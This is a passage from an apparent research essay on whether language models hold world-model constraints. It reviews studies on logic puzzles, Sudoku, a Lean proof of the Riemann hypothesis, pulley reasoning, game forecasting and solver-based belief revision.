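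Next-state training is the closer of the two to the basic training of language models, and sceptics can point out that it produced a lookup table that tended to copy. But ordinary text often leaves out the middle term, as when someone mentions a friend's grandmother. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) used plain next-token prediction on text about 2,048 items arranged in rings. Some statements gave a single step, and others gave several steps at once without the items in between. Certain relations, such as the next item anticlockwise, never appeared on their own, although their opposites did. The model got the unstated relations right between 94% and 99% of the time. The test was easier than in a monoid world, because these relations did appear inside longer chains. Even so, a model can evidently learn constraints through next-token prediction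 if the text has the right form.

The results give evidence both for and against the representation view. The successful networks succeeded because they came to represent a state in the same way whether they received it as input or reached it by an action. A supporter of the view could say that this is a proper representation of the state and that the constraints follow from it. However, next-state networks failed even though they received the exact state at every step and used it to predict every observed transition, so having and using the state is not enough to succeed.

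None of this connects the study to the older work on constraints. Detkov and Thomson cite nothing from 1986, and their constraints are exact equalities that a network must discover, whereas the older constraints were weights that a designer set. Most of their networks were tiny, and their worlds had about a thousand states. The largest language model they tested had 14 billion weights, and each language result at that scale comes from a single training run.

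One useful follow-up would be to repeat the biographies experiment without any sentence that links a person to a grandparent. Another would be to change a premise by taking a compositional network that has inferred transitions at depths 1 and 2 and training it further on a world where a few observed transitions differ but the constraint still holds. Further training seems safer than editing the weights directly. When Nishi and colleagues edited one fact in their ring world to point two places away from the truth, accuracy on other facts fell by about 67 percentage points.

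If the network derives its conclusions from the premises, the conclusions that depend on the altered transitions should change soon afterwards, first at depth 1 and then at depth 2, and the others should stay the same. If it stores each conclusion separately, as a sceptic would expect, the old answers should persist. Experimenters could also track the vectors for the states. If conclusions changed only when the vectors for the states involved changed, that would favour the representation view. If conclusions changed while those vectors stayed the same, that would suggest that the relations between actions were responsible.

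## Does reasoning while answering count as having the constraints?

GPT-4o could not combine two newly learned facts when it had to answer immediately, but it did well when it could write out the intermediate step. Leading models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they may derive conclusions from facts that their weights do not link. Whether such a model has the constraints depends on whether one counts the written reasoning as part of the model.

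On one view, a world model is whatever the whole system can derive, using the text it writes and any program it runs. Rumelhart and colleagues took roughly this view of people in 1986, when they explained long multiplication as a series of easy steps on paper. Few people would say that someone who needs the paper doesn't understand multiplication. A network also has a fixed number of layers, and it would be odd to call a constraint absent because deriving its tenth consequence takes more than one pass.

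The opposite position is that the constraint must be in the network's own representation, because that representation guides the network when nobody has asked it to reason. Similarly, someone who could work out from a timetable that the last train has gone may still walk to the station because they haven't stopped to work it out. The first position can also seem too generous. A program can solve any Sudoku by trying every grid and discarding those that break the rules, and a network that merely copied the puzzle into that program would also count as having the constraints.

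### Is the written reasoning the derivation?

The first position is easiest to defend if the written steps produce the answer. Researchers disagree about whether they do, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks that models do something closer to "approximate retrieval" from their training text, and that the written steps mainly make a good answer more likely. When his laboratory replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In another study, 30% to 60% of the steps that open models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on their answers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and that some of the critical results came from a quirk in models that are now obsolete.

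These findings are good evidence that the text is not a faithful record of how the model got its answer, but weaker evidence that no derivation takes place. Even if 60% of the steps don't affect the answer, the other 40% may be necessary. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace the written steps, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from extra computation. On the first position, that computation counts too, though nobody can check the derivation by reading it.

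### Logic grids

Constraint puzzles avoid some of this uncertainty, because the prompt states all the rules and the answer follows from them. In a logic grid, or zebra puzzle, clues determine which person lives in which house, with which pet, car and so on. The four-seat puzzle had 24 possible arrangements, while a logic grid with six houses and six properties has (6!)⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on 1,400 such puzzles, with and without a constraint solver. With the solver, the language model turns each clue into a command, and the solver searches for arrangements that satisfy them all. If the solver finds none, the program prompts the language model to loosen at least one clue. If it finds several, the language model has to look for something it missed. The table gives the share of puzzles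 solved with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Possible arrangements | Language model alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 55.0% | 92.5% |
| 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁸ | 6.5% | 88.5% |
| 10¹⁸ to 10³⁰ | 0.8% | 52.1% |
| 10³⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | 0.0% | 38.8% |

Part of the fall comes from a limit on reply length, which was 4,096 tokens for the first four puzzle sizes and 30,720 for the last two. With the solver, another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved 34% of the puzzles of the fourth size but 94% of those of the fifth, a rise that is hard to explain except by the higher limit. But Qwen3 without the solver solved almost none of the largest puzzles, even with the higher limit.

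The language model could evidently read most of the clues, since the solver got the right answer from its commands, but it could not reliably propagate the constraints. Crediting it with the whole solution would still be generous, because the researchers built the rule that no two houses share a pet into the solver's encoding.

These figures also understate what larger models could do. As of June 2026, the best official score on the 1,000 smaller puzzles was 91.7%, achieved by o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, without a solver.

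### Sudoku

Sudoku was much harder for language models until recently. Seely (2025) reported that the best models solved fewer than 15% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Bench, which includes many unusual rules. Sakana AI (2025), which released the benchmark, described how models placed digits in locally consistent steps until they reached a contradiction near the end. In April 2026, two of the six models in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) had isolated successes at the easiest level of Sudoku, and all six failed at the harder levels.

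The newest scores are much higher. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) used Sudoku-Extreme, a set of puzzles that require long chains of deduction. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles. In October, on a set of 50, GPT-6 Astra solved 68%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44%. Opus averaged about 51,000 tokens per puzzle.

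Many of the October failures were unfinished attempts. Opus ran out of tokens on 14 puzzles, and technical errors ended 6 of Astra's attempts and 11 of Sol's. But Sol also returned 12 finished grids that broke a row, column or box rule. Checking a finished grid takes far less work than filling one, so these grids are evidence that a model can fail to apply a rule it has learned, even when it has room to do so.

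Davis and colleagues trained a small language model to give the finished grid with no written reasoning. They trained and tested separate copies on puzzles with different numbers of blank cells. Accuracy was 99% with one blank, 56% with 16, 9% with 32, and zero on the real puzzles, which have about 56 blanks. This model is far smaller than the ones tested in October, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

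Their main system falls between the two positions. It is a network with only 800,000 parameters that keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell. On each round it removes the digits it classifies as impossible, much as a solver eliminated seats for Ana and Cleo. If it gets stuck, it guesses a digit, and if it detects a contradiction, it starts again. The network learned the elimination step from 1,000 solved puzzles, and nobody programmed the rules of Sudoku into that step. It solved 99.999% of 422,786 test puzzles.

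Reasoning while answering can draw out more of what a learned constraint implies, but it can't correct the constraint. In a variant on snowflake-shaped grids, Davis and colleagues trained the network on medium-sized grids and tested it on larger ones. It solved 79% with a single call and 99.4% with a search by repeated elimination and guessing. When they trained it only on small grids of up to 36 cells and tested it on grids of 60, search raised its accuracy from 22% to 50%, but 31% of its answers were wrong because the search had found grids that the network accepted but that broke the rules.

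### A proof from stated axioms

Mathematics is the clearest case of reaching new conclusions without new observations. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones.

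The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after checking that the statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the only three axioms the proof uses beyond the basic rules of Lean's logic: equivalent statements are equal, related items become equal when grouped into classes, and one can choose a member of any nonempty collection.

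In the notation of the constraint account, D is empty here and C contains the axioms, so the hypothesis was already in Cn(D, C). Every mathematician who accepted the axioms held constraints that entail it, but nobody derived it for 167 years. It would therefore be absurd to credit a system with everything its constraints entail. Anyone who holds that a world model is what the whole system can derive has to specify how much time the system has and which tools and people it includes. Here it included Alpöge, Claude and Lean.

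The proof also shows how far a derivation can go when the rules are explicit. Rubinstein (2026), who repeated the checks, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems Alpöge released depend on 1,484,729 separate declarations. No text contained the proof, so the model could not have retrieved it whole. Kambhampati could still argue that the model combined familiar kinds of step and that a checker removed the bad ones. The finished proof doesn't show whether the model found it that way.

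The proof also doesn't show that a model can learn the rules of a domain. The axioms were exact and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, but in most domains nobody supplies the rules. The proof also leaves Poincaré's question open. Rubinstein's readable guide, written with several AI models, was 265 pages long on 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Three days later, a team at Anthropic and Claude posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

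### The same task sixteen times

A system that can derive a difficult theorem may still be unreliable on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers sampled six answers to each question and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row.

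The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on this stricter measure. Most of that drop is expected, because completing a family takes 16 correct answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would complete a family only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions.

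The pattern of errors is more informative than the total. Among the twelve best models, failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, and most families with any errors had only one. This looks more like an ability that some detail can disrupt than a complete lack of the ability. People are not perfectly consistent either, and individual human raters answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time.

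Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned. With Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised the strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. More reasoning helps when a model has the right facts and must combine them, but helps little when it has misread the image. The test is only indirect evidence about coherence because it measures whether answers are right, not whether they fit together.

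### Pulleys that are connected to nothing

A model can also answer correctly when its written reasoning is wrong. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) asked models to judge the mechanical advantage of pulley systems described in the code of a drawing program. Mechanical advantage is the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but has to pull the rope twice as far.

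The first study used 810 diagrams of pulley systems with mechanical advantages from 1 to 5. Four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, gave the exact value 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five values. Their estimates rose with the true value, but mostly because they rose with the number of pulleys. Counting pulleys is often a good heuristic, but some diagrams included pulleys that only redirect the rope, which raise the count without changing the advantage.

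In the second study, each working system appeared beside a jumble of the same parts in random places, and the models had to choose the one with the greater mechanical advantage. They chose correctly 81% of the time, but their explanations usually treated both systems as functional. In one correct answer, GPT-4 explained that the system it chose had "more pulleys", although both had three.

The third study replaced the jumbles with systems that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. The two models still available, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, averaged 50.8%, no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 55%, slightly above chance, but it did not tend to succeed on the same pairs when the researchers swapped left and right, so it probably hadn't understood them.

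The third study matters most for the constraint account because its two systems differ only in how their parts constrain one another. Robertson and Wolff (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *LLMs have "mental" models*, a shorter version with only the first two studies. The models could reason step by step in all three studies, but this did not prevent their failures. These models are now old and predate training for long reasoning, so the results don't establish how current models would do.

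### A game with hidden settings

Newer models have a related weakness when they must infer some of a domain's rules. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade and fight. The game engine follows fixed rules, but settings such as the speed of research differ between worlds and are hidden from the models. Eleven models read reports of a game's history, then had to forecast what would happen next, infer the hidden settings, and predict the effect of an intervention such as adding money to a treasury. The researchers ran each saved game forward with and without the intervention.

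To score the predicted size of an effect, they used

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

If a change raises income by 10, a prediction of 10 scores 1, a prediction of no change scores 0, and a prediction of 25 scores −0.5. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, so they would have done better by predicting no change. Most got the direction right more often than chance, but they overreacted, and they typically changed their forecasts about as much for irrelevant edits as for real ones. The best forecaster of ordinary quantities, GLM-5.3, was slightly worse than chance at inferring the civilisations' traits.

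The researchers also gave one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, tools and a manual of the engine's rules and of regularities from other worlds.

| Task (0 is the baseline) | Sol alone | Sol with manual and tools | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting quantities | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Inferring hidden settings | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Direction of an effect | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Size of an effect | −0.60 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

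The manual and tools helped Sol modestly on ordinary forecasts and a lot on tasks that depend on how the game works. The most likely explanation is that Sol could reason from the rules but had not worked them out from the reports. Sol received the manual and tools together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Reasoning also helped when Sol wrote and ran a small simulator of the game, which improved its predictions of effects. To write the simulator, Sol had to state constraints that its ordinary answers could leave vague.

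### Solvers that correct a model's beliefs

A separate program can make a model's conflicting answers agree. BeliefBank, a system from 2021, stored a language model's yes-or-no answers about plants and animals, along with constraints supplied by people. A solver then looked for the changes with the lowest total penalty that would make the answers consistent. REFLEX, from 2023, had the language model itself produce the reasons for and against an answer, linked them into a graph of beliefs, and used a solver to resolve the conflicts.

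A small belief graph shows the method. Suppose a model's answers are that a whale is a fish (confidence 5), is a mammal (6) and feeds its young on milk (3). Two constraints each have a weight of 20: nothing is both a fish and a mammal, and anything that feeds its young on milk is a mammal. The penalty for a revision is the total confidence of the beliefs it rejects plus the total weight of the constraints it still breaks.

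| Rejected beliefs | Constraints still broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fish and mammal | 20 |
| Fish | None | 5 |
| Mammal | Milk implies mammal | 6 + 20 = 26 |
| Mammal and milk | None | 6 + 3 = 9 |

The other four combinations also have penalties above 5, so the solver rejects "fish". The belief about milk makes the belief about mammals harder to reject, because rejecting one means rejecting both. But if the model's confidence in "fish" were 10, rejecting "mammal" and "milk" would have the lowest penalty. The solver would then conclude that the whale is a fish that gives no milk, which is coherent but false. It can avoid such errors only to the extent that the model's confidence is reliable.

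Later systems divide the work differently. Skaisgiris and colleagues describe a 2025 design by Allen and colleagues in which the language model judges what is true within a formal logic that tolerates contradictions. Skaisgiris and colleagues' own puzzle system applies a solver to clues instead of beliefs. In all these systems the solver does not change the network's weights, so without it the same model would still call the whale a fish. On the first position, the combined system has the constraint about fish and mammals, while on the second, the language model still lacks it.

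### What would separate the two positions

The disagreement is partly about words, but the two positions imply opposite conclusions about some cases that experimenters could construct. They could train a model on two invented facts in separate documents, one saying that the Harbour Bridge closes on Sundays and the other that Mill Street is reachable only by that bridge, and then ask it, without mentioning the bridge, to plan a week of deliveries. Suppose the model sends a van to Mill Street on Sunday, yet correctly explains, when asked, that no van could get there that day. It would count as having the constraint on the first position, because it can derive the consequence, but not on the second, because the constraint did not guide its plan. If such cases became rare as models reasoned for longer, the choice between the positions would matter less in practice.

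Editing the text midway would help to settle the separate question of whether the model derives its answer from what it writes. In the four-seat puzzle, an experimenter could wait until the model has written that Ana is in seat 3 and change the 3 to a 1. A model that derives its answer from the text should either place Cleo according to the false seat or report the conflict with the clue that puts Ana to the right of Ben. If the model gives the original answer without comment, the derivation happened outside the text.

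The hardest cases for the first position are domains whose rules nobody states. Experimenters could take an artificial world like those of Detkov and Thomson, give one group of models its constraints in words and another group only observed transitions, and vary how long each model may reason. If longer reasoning improved only the first group's answers, it would be propagating constraints but not supplying them, and the constraints would have to come from training. If models in the second group began to write down the correct rules and apply them to steps they had never seen, reasoning would have supplied the constraints too.
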